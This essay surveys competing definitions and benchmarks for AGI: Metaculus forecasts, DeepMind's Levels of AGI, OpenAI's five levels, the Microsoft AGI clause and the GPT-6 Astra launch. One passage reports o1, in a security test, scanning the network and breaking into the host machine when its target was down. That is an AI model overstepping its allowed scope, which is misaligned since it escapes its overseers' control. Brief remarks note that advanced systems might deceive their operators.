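In the 2021 paper that introduced APPS, the best model tested solved fewer than 1 percent of the interview-level problems. Models have since won top results in programming contests with harder problems, so a score of 90 percent is very likely achievable. But developers now report results on newer coding tests, and no well-known score settles this criterion.

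No robot has yet publicly demonstrated that it can build the model car. The question requires one demonstration, in which the robot must follow instructions written for people. This combines reading with fine control of small parts, and robots still have a long way to go, since they are only now learning to fold towels. A robot programmed for one particular kit wouldn't count, because the question requires general robotic ability.

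### Harnad's hierarchy

The order of the tests, with games and quizzes first, then conversation, then a robot, closely resembles a hierarchy by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In a paper from 2000 he distinguished these levels of Turing test:

- t1, a "toy" that reproduces a fragment of human ability, such as playing chess;
- T2, a machine whose written conversation nobody can tell from a person's, even over a lifetime as a pen pal;
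- T3, a robot that also matches everything people can do in the physical world;
- T4, a machine that matches people's internal workings as well, down to the nervous system;
- T5, a machine that is physically indistinguishable from a person.

Montezuma's Revenge, the SAT and the Winograd schemas are t1 tests. The Turing tests in the two questions are short samples of T2, and the model car is a sample of T3. Harnad would probably regard even these samples as toys, because two hours is a tiny part of a lifetime. In 1992 he objected to treating the Turing test as a trick to fool judges for a few minutes.

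He also doubted that a machine could pass T2 without the abilities needed for T3, because he thought words get their meaning from contact with the things they refer to. In his view, a program that had only processed text would eventually reveal that it didn't know what the words were about. Language models converse far better than robots handle objects, which is evidence against his view for short conversations, but it may still hold for conversations that last years.

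The two Metaculus questions are not cumulative, unlike Harnad's levels, where T3 includes everything in T2 by definition. A system could count as "general" without being "weakly general" if it passed the two-hour conversation, built the car, and met the knowledge and coding thresholds but never learned an Atari game. Most forecasters expect systems to pass the easier tests first, but the rules don't guarantee it.

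### Why the easier date moved later

In February 2021, the median forecast for the easier question, on weakly general AI, was 2036, according to Astral Codex Ten. The forecast moved much earlier over the next few years. Sarma and colleagues write that forecasts under the two questions' rules dropped from 50 years away to five. Since the summer of 2025, though, the date for weakly general AI has moved later.

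| Forecast as of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | not available | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The 2025 figures come from saved copies of Metaculus's question pages, the March figure from Longterm Wiki, and the July 2026 figures from Metaculus's list of AGI questions, where both questions were still open. Some of the movement is noise. The median for weakly general AI was October 2027 in a copy that seems to date from February 2025, and 2 May 2027 in mid-July 2025.

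Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved back by 16 months, while the date for general AI moved by only three. If the 16-month delay reflected forecasters' disappointment with AI, the date for general AI should have moved at least as much, since general AI requires harder versions of the same abilities and robotics too.

The passage of time explains the difference better. In August 2025, the forecast gave weakly general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50 percent by 19 April 2027 and 75 percent by 5 June 2030. Once January 2026 had passed without a result, the first 25 percent was ruled out. The median of the remaining 75 percent falls at the original 62.5 percent point, about halfway between April 2027 and June 2030. A forecaster who learned nothing else would therefore have moved the median to around late 2028, slightly later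 than the actual median in July 2026. For general AI, the forecast gave only a 25 percent chance of arrival before November 2027, so a year without a result ruled out much less.

This calculation doesn't explain why January passed without a result, which probably has more to do with the question's rules than with the technology. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when its developers credibly state that it can. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. But the Loebner contest no longer runs, companies gain little from demonstrating a system on an old Atari game, and the limit on SAT exams in the training data discourages careful developers from making such a statement. A model could therefore have all the required abilities for some time before anyone combined them in a form that satisfies the rules.

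The forecasters offer little help. One of the more popular "key factors" users had posted beside the question by October 2025, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. A separate Metaculus question asked when an AI would learn to play Montezuma's Revenge in under 30 minutes. In November 2025 its median was April 2026, a year and a half before the date for weakly general AI, so its 62 forecasters apparently didn't see the game as the main obstacle. But about 1,700 people had forecast on the question on weakly general AI, and learning to play a game may not mean exploring all of it.

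### A name for every threshold

If "AGI" can mean what either question describes, or something else, one remedy is to give each definition its own name. A draft list from 2022 does this for 18 definitions. It begins with "Nano AGI", which only has to beat chance on an unfamiliar multiple-choice test, and ends with "Impossible AGI", for people who will never accept that a machine is truly general. The list includes both Metaculus questions, as well as "Truck AGI", which can drive a truck across America, and "Lawyer AGI", which can win a court case whose outcome isn't obvious in advance. Another entry, based on Turing's original game, requires a machine to pass as a woman in a ten-minute chat more often than a randomly chosen American man would.

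Separate names would help people who agree on the facts see that they disagree only about a word. The same forecasters could also give a date for each definition, which would show how much of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from differing definitions.

The names haven't caught on, and the list adds to the older definitions without replacing them. Its author noted that most people would fail most of the tests, which is a problem for a definition of human-level intelligence. The order of the list is also a problem if it is used as a scale. "IMO AGI", which requires gold-medal mathematics, comes after "Gold Turing AGI", which requires passing a two-hour Turing test, but models reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in 2025 and none has yet passed the two-hour test.

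## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI use the same wide range of tasks at every level, and a system moves up by doing them better than a larger share of skilled people. The roadmap and the dated lists put different tasks at different stages, so their order depended on guesses about which tasks would be harder for machines.

Morris and colleagues, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, published the framework in November 2023, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. One of them, Shane Legg, also co-authored the universal intelligence formula. The levels are much less precise than the formula, but they compare machines with people.

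### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine definitions of AGI that they compared:

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to resemble a brain, as Gubrud's 1997 definition required, or be conscious, which nobody has an agreed way to detect.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Test cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve thinking about thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
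4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if the law or its owner's caution keeps it from doing so.
5. Choose tasks that people value in real life, a property called ecological validity.
6. Describe the path to AGI and not only its endpoint.

These principles count against several well-known tests. Morris and colleagues think the Turing test often shows only how easy people are to fool. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues liked the task's complexity but thought profit was too narrow a goal, and worried that an AI might pursue it in harmful ways. The fourth principle also separates what AI can do from what employers use it for, two things that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may have confused.

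### Five grades of performance, two of breadth

The framework is a table with performance in the rows and generality in the columns.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
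| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; the best language models at short essays and simple coding | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The protein program AlphaFold; the game programs AlphaZero and Stockfish | None |

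The paper's example systems have hardly changed between versions. Gemini is a later addition, since Google announced it in December 2023, a month after the first version. The September 2025 revision has the same examples as the January 2024 version, but it renames level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which Morris and colleagues think describes it better.

The upper levels are hard to tell apart. Deep Blue is at level 4 even though it beat the world chess champion, perhaps because it won the match by a single point. To separate level 3 from level 4, a tester needs people from the top one percent, and a random sample of 100 skilled adults has a 37 percent chance of including none of them ($0.99^{100}$). A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The tester would have to repeat this for every task.

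A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues suggest that it might have abilities no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the description does not include running a whole organization, which is the highest of OpenAI's five levels.

### How a system gets its general level

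A system's general level is the highest standard it meets on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models Emerging overall.

The result depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose that an invented system takes ten tests and gets these results:

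| Task | Percentile of skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Simple coding | 99 |
| Mathematics problems | 97 |
| Short essays | 96 |
| Translation | 94 |
| Summarizing reports | 93 |
| Factual questions | 91 |
| Reading charts | 72 |
| Planning an event | 55 |
| Learning an unfamiliar game | 30 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 10 |

The same ten scores support three different levels, depending on how many tasks count as "most". If six tasks are enough, the level depends on the sixth-highest score, which is 91, so the system is Expert. If eight are required, it is Competent. If nine are required, the ninth-highest score is 30, which is below the threshold for Competent, so the system is only Emerging, provided that it at least matches an unskilled person on those nine tasks.

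Morris and colleagues define the levels by "most" tasks without fixing a number. When they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. That is closer to nine tasks than to six. They also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. If learning new skills were compulsory, the invented system could not be Expert under any rule, because it scores only 30 at learning an unfamiliar game.

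If the set of tasks and the rule are fixed, levels 2 to 5 are cumulative by definition, because a system that beats 90 percent of skilled adults on six tasks also beats half of them on those tasks. The checklist and the roadmap did not guarantee this. But a reader can no longer tell from the level which tasks a system can do. If "most" means six out of ten, two Competent systems may have passed only two of the same tasks, whereas if it means nine, they must have at least eight in common.

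A system can also perform differently in tests than in use. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 no higher than Expert because it sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They add that it may be only Competent in practice, since most users don't know how to write prompts that produce its best results. They want tests that come close to real use, which is hard to reconcile with their principle of judging potential. A tester would have to decide whether an expert or an ordinary user writes the prompts.

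### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues use a second scale to describe how people and an AI divide the work. The last column of the table gives the capability they think is likely to make each arrangement workable.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability likely to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
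| 1. Tool | A person is in control and AI does minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The two work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
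| 5. Agent | AI works on its own | A fully independent personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from capability because a single scale would suggest that a more capable system should always have more control. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people may still have good reasons to limit it. A school might ban AI from an exam, and a hospital might have a doctor make every final decision, however good the AI is. The risks also change with the level of autonomy. Someone who uses a language model as a consultant may trust it too much, while a fully autonomous system might pursue aims that its makers never intended.

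The separation between capability levels and autonomy levels is easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues, for instance, write that the framework describes the progress of AI capability along an autonomy axis. The separation is also incomplete. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at autonomy level 5 knows when to consult people and can otherwise behave as intended without constant supervision. Knowing when to consult people is one of the metacognitive abilities that the capability levels are supposed to test.

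The independent researcher Samuel Presgraves (2026) raises a different objection in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*. He argues that the autonomy levels describe what people choose to let a system do, not how far it directs itself. To test self-direction, he proposes removing every request, schedule and outside event and checking whether the system still does anything. On his scale from 0 to 5, the coding agent Claude Code scores 2.29 while working on a task and 0.57 while idle.

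Presgraves did all the scoring himself, mostly from public documents, and the only system to pass his idle test is one he developed, so the scores are weak evidence. But his distinction is sound, because an agent may complete a long project without help and still do nothing until someone gives it a task. Morris and colleagues wanted to assess the risks of particular uses, and for that purpose it makes sense to measure how much control people hand over.

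### The comparison with self-driving cars

SAE International's levels of driving automation also run from 0 to 5, but they don't measure how well a car drives. They describe how the car and the driver share the work:

- At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.
- At level 3 it drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when asked.
- At level 4 nobody needs to take over, but the car can drive itself only within set limits, such as one city in good weather.
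- At level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

The driving levels therefore resemble the autonomy scale more than the levels of AGI. A level 5 car is more general than a level 4 car because it can handle more places and conditions. A level 4 taxi could still drive more safely than a level 5 car on the streets the taxi serves. Morris and colleagues separate autonomy from generality, which SAE combines, and add a comparison with human skill.

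The two frameworks also differ in how a system gets its level. A manufacturer assigns a driving level according to what it designed the car to do, and because driving is a single job, it can work out the parts in advance. The levels of AGI borrow the familiar form of the driving levels but are harder to apply, because they require measuring people and machines on tasks that nobody has yet listed.

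Morris and colleagues think a level 5 car would probably count as Superhuman narrow AI. Exceptional performance might be enough by their definitions, but they suspect the public would demand a car that drives better than any human. Even then, some people would want a car with no automation, to teach a learner or for pleasure.

### A living benchmark

The framework's most obvious gap is that it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues say that drawing one up is too complex for a single team and needs people from many organizations and disciplines. They say it should cover areas including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social understanding, creativity and learning, and that some tasks should be open-ended, even if people then have to judge the results. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, took up part of this work in their 2026 framework of ten mental faculties.

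No finite list of tasks could cover everything a general system might do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to under an agreed procedure. A system that passes the great majority, including the new tasks, would count as having reached the level for practical purposes. It might still fail some task that nobody has tried, but they expect any such task to be too unusual to matter. To show that a system falls short of a level, testers need to find tasks that people can typically do but the system can't.

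This would make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, but it could also make the level unstable. Suppose a system passes nine of ten tasks, and testers then look for its weaknesses and add five tasks that it fails. Its pass rate drops from 90 to 60 percent although the system hasn't changed. A developer could also raise the rate artificially by adding five easy tasks. The agreed procedure would have to produce a fair sample of what people do, and designing it may be as hard as writing the original list.

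Morris and colleagues lean toward including dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in an AGI benchmark because most of these skills also have good uses. Testers could test them in a closed environment. But malicious developers could use a public test of deception to train a more deceptive model.

### Who counts as skilled

A system's percentile depends on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues count only people with the relevant skill, but most skills have no clear boundary, so the group is still not well defined. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults who can write code, 100 are professionals. A program that beats 880 of the 900 amateurs and 30 of the professionals is at the 91st percentile of the whole group, which makes it Expert. Compared with the professionals alone, it is at the 30th percentile, which makes it Emerging.

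Morris and colleagues don't consistently follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing. A comparison with professional illustrators might have given a lower level.

The comparison also depends on which tools people may use, since mathematicians can do far more with software than with a pencil. Morris and colleagues would decide this task by task, according to what people use in real life. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety features. This is reasonable, but it means the standard will rise as tools improve. If skilled adults routinely work with AI, a system could fall behind them without getting any worse.

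### Physical tasks and the width of level 1

Morris and colleagues count physical skill as a gain in generality but don't require it for AGI. They point out that most definitions focus on cognitive tasks, and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind. Slow progress is a reason to expect physical milestones later, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. A better reason is that people may want to know when AI can do most desk work, regardless of what robots can do. Morris and colleagues also allow that a system may need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case physical skill would matter after all.

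Level 1, by contrast, includes too much. Its general column covers every system between an unskilled person and the median skilled adult. Under a rule of nine tasks, the invented system with six scores above 90 would share level 1 with the original ChatGPT. An AI that does worse than an unskilled person has no level, since level 0 is for things that aren't AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five grades of generality would separate some of these systems by breadth.

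In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2024) expect AGI systems to remain uneven, so they recommend that the documentation developers release with a model list the levels it reaches on different tasks. This would solve the problem of describing an uneven system with a single level, but readers would then learn more from the separate results than from the overall level.

### Planning for level 4

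The most substantial use of the levels so far is in Google DeepMind's own safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from AGI. It plans for Exceptional AGI, and was the first to use this new name for level 4. Planning for level 4 fits the earlier framework, in which Morris and colleagues linked Expert AGI mainly to job losses and economic disruption, and expected many of the most extreme risks to emerge at level 4 and above. For example, a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them.

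Shah and colleagues leave superintelligence for later research. They assume that general capabilities won't jump far ahead as long as developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. If so, researchers can study each level of capability before they face the next, although AI that speeds up AI research could leave them little time to do so. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favor safety measures that developers could add to current systems quickly.

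This plan uses Level 4 only as an example. Shah and colleagues say that the risks do not begin at any single level, because different harms require different capabilities. The company decides when to restrict access to a model or tighten security by testing for specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

The September 2025 revision doesn't establish how recent models rate. It still lists only Emerging systems in the general column, but its discussion of language models is as of September 2023, before several generations of improvement.

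The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites that revision and argues that the models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were not yet Competent. He didn't run a test. He listed things at which he thought the models were worse than almost all people:

- managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom;
- navigating websites and other visual settings;
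- dealing with people who try to cheat them;
- learning from more than about a week of experience;
- knowing how confident to be in a statement.

These are serious gaps, and two of them are metacognitive. But Todd also thought that the models were at expert level in coding tasks that take several hours and in mathematical and scientific questions with known answers, and that they were increasingly able to do other office work that takes less than a day. That might be enough for Competent if "most" means just over half of all tasks, but his verdict is much stronger if it means nearly all. Some of the list may also be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has finished the game Portal, although with software that gave it its location.

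*Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here* (Duraisamy, 2026) discusses a *Nature* article in which Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that human-level machine intelligence has arrived. They define general intelligence as breadth and depth, without requiring perfection or universality. Morris and colleagues use the same two dimensions, but breadth and depth alone don't give a percentile, so the article's conclusion doesn't place any model on their scale.

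After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced that "competent" AGI had arrived. "Competent" is the first of Forrester's four stages, in which a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. In Morris and colleagues' table, a system limited to one domain would be narrow, however well it performed.

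## OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's five levels rank AI systems by the role they can fill, from a chatbot to an entire organization. The company's first plan for measuring progress was closer to the scales based on games. OpenAI (2016) published four technical goals in June of that year, signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk:

1. Build a "living metric" of how well an agent achieves its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments.
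2. Get an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework.
3. Build an agent that can carry out a complex task described in ordinary language, and ask for clarification if the task is ambiguous.
4. Train a single agent that can solve any game in the first version of the metric.

The metric resembles Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, except that the user's intention replaces a fixed reward. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software that let an agent use games and other programs through a virtual keyboard and mouse. Dice's *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI* (2016) quotes its aim of developing a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly.

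The five levels leave out games and robots. Conversation, which the 2016 goals described as having no promising method, is now level 1. Agents that ask for clarification took longer to develop. The article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes without asking anything, while GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into.

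OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work. This is much harder to test than the 2016 metric, which involves running an agent through a set of environments. Applying the charter's definition requires knowing how well people do most jobs and how much each job is worth.

### What Bloomberg reported

OpenAI presented the levels to its employees on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported them two days later. The table combines the short definitions from an internal document, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), with the descriptions in Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*.

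| Level | Short definition | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in 2024 |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
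| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

Most of this comes from a company spokesperson and the internal document. Altman, the chief executive, repeated the list in public that September. Bloomberg reported that the company's leaders also demonstrated a version of GPT-4 with skills close to human reasoning, but this is less certain because it came from one unnamed person. The spokesperson said only that OpenAI is always testing new capabilities.

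Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels, which the company considered a work in progress and which included no tests. Of the four choices that every scale requires, OpenAI had made only the order explicit, and the thresholds it gave are loose. A program that sends one email meets the short definition of an agent, but not the requirement to act for several days. A pocket calculator can "aid in invention" without inventing anything itself.

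Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI falls on the scale. The charter's definition of AGI could fit more than one level. Few jobs consist mainly of inventing things, so a reliable agent might outperform people at most paid work while still at level 3. If the most valuable work includes running large companies, AGI might require level 5.

### Human-level or superhuman?

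An early critic of the scale objected that its upper levels describe superintelligence instead of human-level AI. The critic used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. Such an intellect could think like a human but much faster, think far better than any human, or combine many smaller intelligences. The critic matched these possibilities to three of the levels, arguing that Reasoners would solve problems far faster than people with doctorates, Innovators might discover what humans can't, and Organizations would join many systems together.

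The objection is strongest for level 5, because no individual can do the work of a large organization. But a thousand copies of a system with an ordinary office worker's skills might manage it, even if no copy were more capable than a person. Some organizations are also small, such as a corner shop. The objection is weaker at level 4, since people invent things all the time and a machine could do so at a human level. It is weakest at level 2, because fast basic problem-solving meets only a small part of Bostrom's definition.

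The critic conceded that OpenAI might mean only systems as capable as people or human organizations. Bloomberg described the goal as software "capable of outperforming humans", so OpenAI may not have meant human ability to be the top of the scale. The objection still shows that a reader can't tell where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins.

### Roles in a doubtful order

The same critic doubted that the levels come in order, and this objection is harder to answer. Many people can act independently for days but can't solve doctorate-level problems, and grocery stores and taxi companies run well without employing anyone with a doctorate. Machines could likewise become agents before they reason reliably, or run an organization without inventing anything.

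Some systems already meet a higher level without meeting a lower one. One example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structure of molecules. Many biologists use it every day, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in R&D World, praises it. It meets the short definition of level 4 because it aids invention, but it can't hold a conversation, which level 1 requires.

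Naming a role also doesn't specify how well a system must perform it. According to Huxiu, an AI managing a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave without question and lost $62,000 in four months. Even "several days" of action is vague without a success rate. Huxiu reports that the time a leading model could work independently fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 percent. Google DeepMind's percentile levels at least specify how good a system has to be, although they lack a list of tasks.

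### Claims to have reached a level

In July 2024 OpenAI's executives told employees that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. On 18 September, at a T-Mobile event, Altman said that the new o1 model had brought OpenAI to the beginning of level 2. He cited its ability to reason, as o1 plans its approach before it answers. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reports that he expected this to make level 3 possible "relatively quickly" but had called the model "still flawed, still limited" the week before. There was no test for level 2, so outsiders could not confirm or refute the claim.

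o1 had already shown some of the behavior of an agent. In one security test, the software it was supposed to attack wasn't running. The model scanned the network, gained access to the machine that hosted the test and got the information it needed that way. It had taken a series of actions that nobody had planned for, at what Altman considered the start of level 2.

The most relevant evidence for level 4 is in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but deleted the post after a mathematician pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions. On 1 August 2026 the company again announced solutions to ten open problems, this time with 249 pages of manuscripts and proofs that a computer can check step by step. In September it claimed that an internal model had solved the Clay Institute's million-dollar problem on the Navier–Stokes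 equations, which describe fluid flow. The Hornet's *Special Edition* treats that result as provisional until other mathematicians have reviewed it. Checked proofs of new results would meet even the stricter description of level 4, at least within mathematics.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set the goals of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

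The definition of the intern overlaps with level 3, but the two measure time differently. Bloomberg's description of an agent is based on how many days the system works, while the intern's is based on how many days a person would need. A fast system might finish a three-day research task in an hour and qualify as an intern without ever working for several days.

Most of OpenAI's evidence concerned how much its researchers used agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at customer prices, and that the research staff logged 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human work. Agents were contributing more at every stage of research, but they rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful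 agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that fails twice before it succeeds logs more effort than one that succeeds immediately. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI's claim is plausible for a system that works under close direction, but a stronger test would have outside researchers judge the finished work on a random sample of tasks.

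The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, suggests that OpenAI has changed its slogan and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, is its "new AGI". OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the same weekend the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies.

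### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made money depend on an undefined threshold, AGI. Microsoft first invested in July 2019, putting in $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology that followed. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's board would decide whether AGI had been achieved, and the clause was meant to keep something so important from belonging to a single company.

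Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs something more concrete than the charter's definition. The two companies changed the terms several times:

- A 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in December 2024, set a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
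- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first.
- In February 2026 they stated that the definition and the process had not changed.
- On 27 April 2026 they replaced the condition with fixed dates.

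Under the original terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. A profit test is more concrete than the charter's definition, but profit is a poor measure of general ability. A narrow product could pass if it sold well, while a general system might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The wording also referred to what the systems *could* earn, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits. The panel would have reduced the conflict of interest, but its members would also have needed a workable definition of AGI.

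Under the new terms, Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The share is 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI (2026) describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

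### "Welcome to the AGI era"

In January 2025 Altman dismissed rumors that OpenAI had built AGI, writing that it had not (Fortune, 2025). In the first half of 2026 Brockman, the company's president, told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there". In late August Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Around the same time Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company had come 80 percent of the way. None of them explained what the remaining 20 percent consisted of.

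Brockman went further when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, and finally said, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

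Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, dismissed the term as marketing. Days earlier, Altman had similarly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, took Brockman more seriously but read his remark as a historical claim. Bauschard compared Astra to the first smartphone, which began an era although it lacked most of what phones do now. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI" and thought it might also begin an era without having passed any test for AGI.

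The published evidence falls well short of showing that Astra meets the charter's definition of AGI. Astra completed 41.4 percent of the tasks on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can carry out business processes across several programs. It ranked below its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Neither test compares Astra with human workers across most jobs, so the results neither support the claim nor rule it out. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, also declined to call the model AGI despite its record score on them.

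After the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2 to 2.0 percent, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University suspected that the company had rerun tests with slightly different settings to find the highest scores.

Other researchers applied demanding standards and objected that Astra lacks something essential. Goertzel told Musser that the model has no creative spark and does only what he could do himself, but faster. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less.

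Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI hasn't arrived, because a true AGI would end the debate. But people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing no matter how capable the system became.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Earlier in 2026 he had defined AGI as an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so by his definition a system can be AGI and still fall far short of level 5.

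## ARC-AGI: ranking systems by how efficiently they learn

OpenAI's levels rank a system by the work it can do, and a company can often raise that rank by training the system on that work. The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a test-taker learns, using puzzles and games it has never seen. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explained the reasoning behind them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and released the first test with the paper. He later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the series.

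### How developers buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can make a system more skilled at any task they know in advance without making it better at handling anything new. They can build in prior knowledge, as IBM's engineers did when they put grandmasters' advice into Deep Blue. They can also give the system more data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met along with a good response, and look up the closest match when it meets a new one. With unlimited practice it could master any video game, but it would have to learn the next one from scratch.

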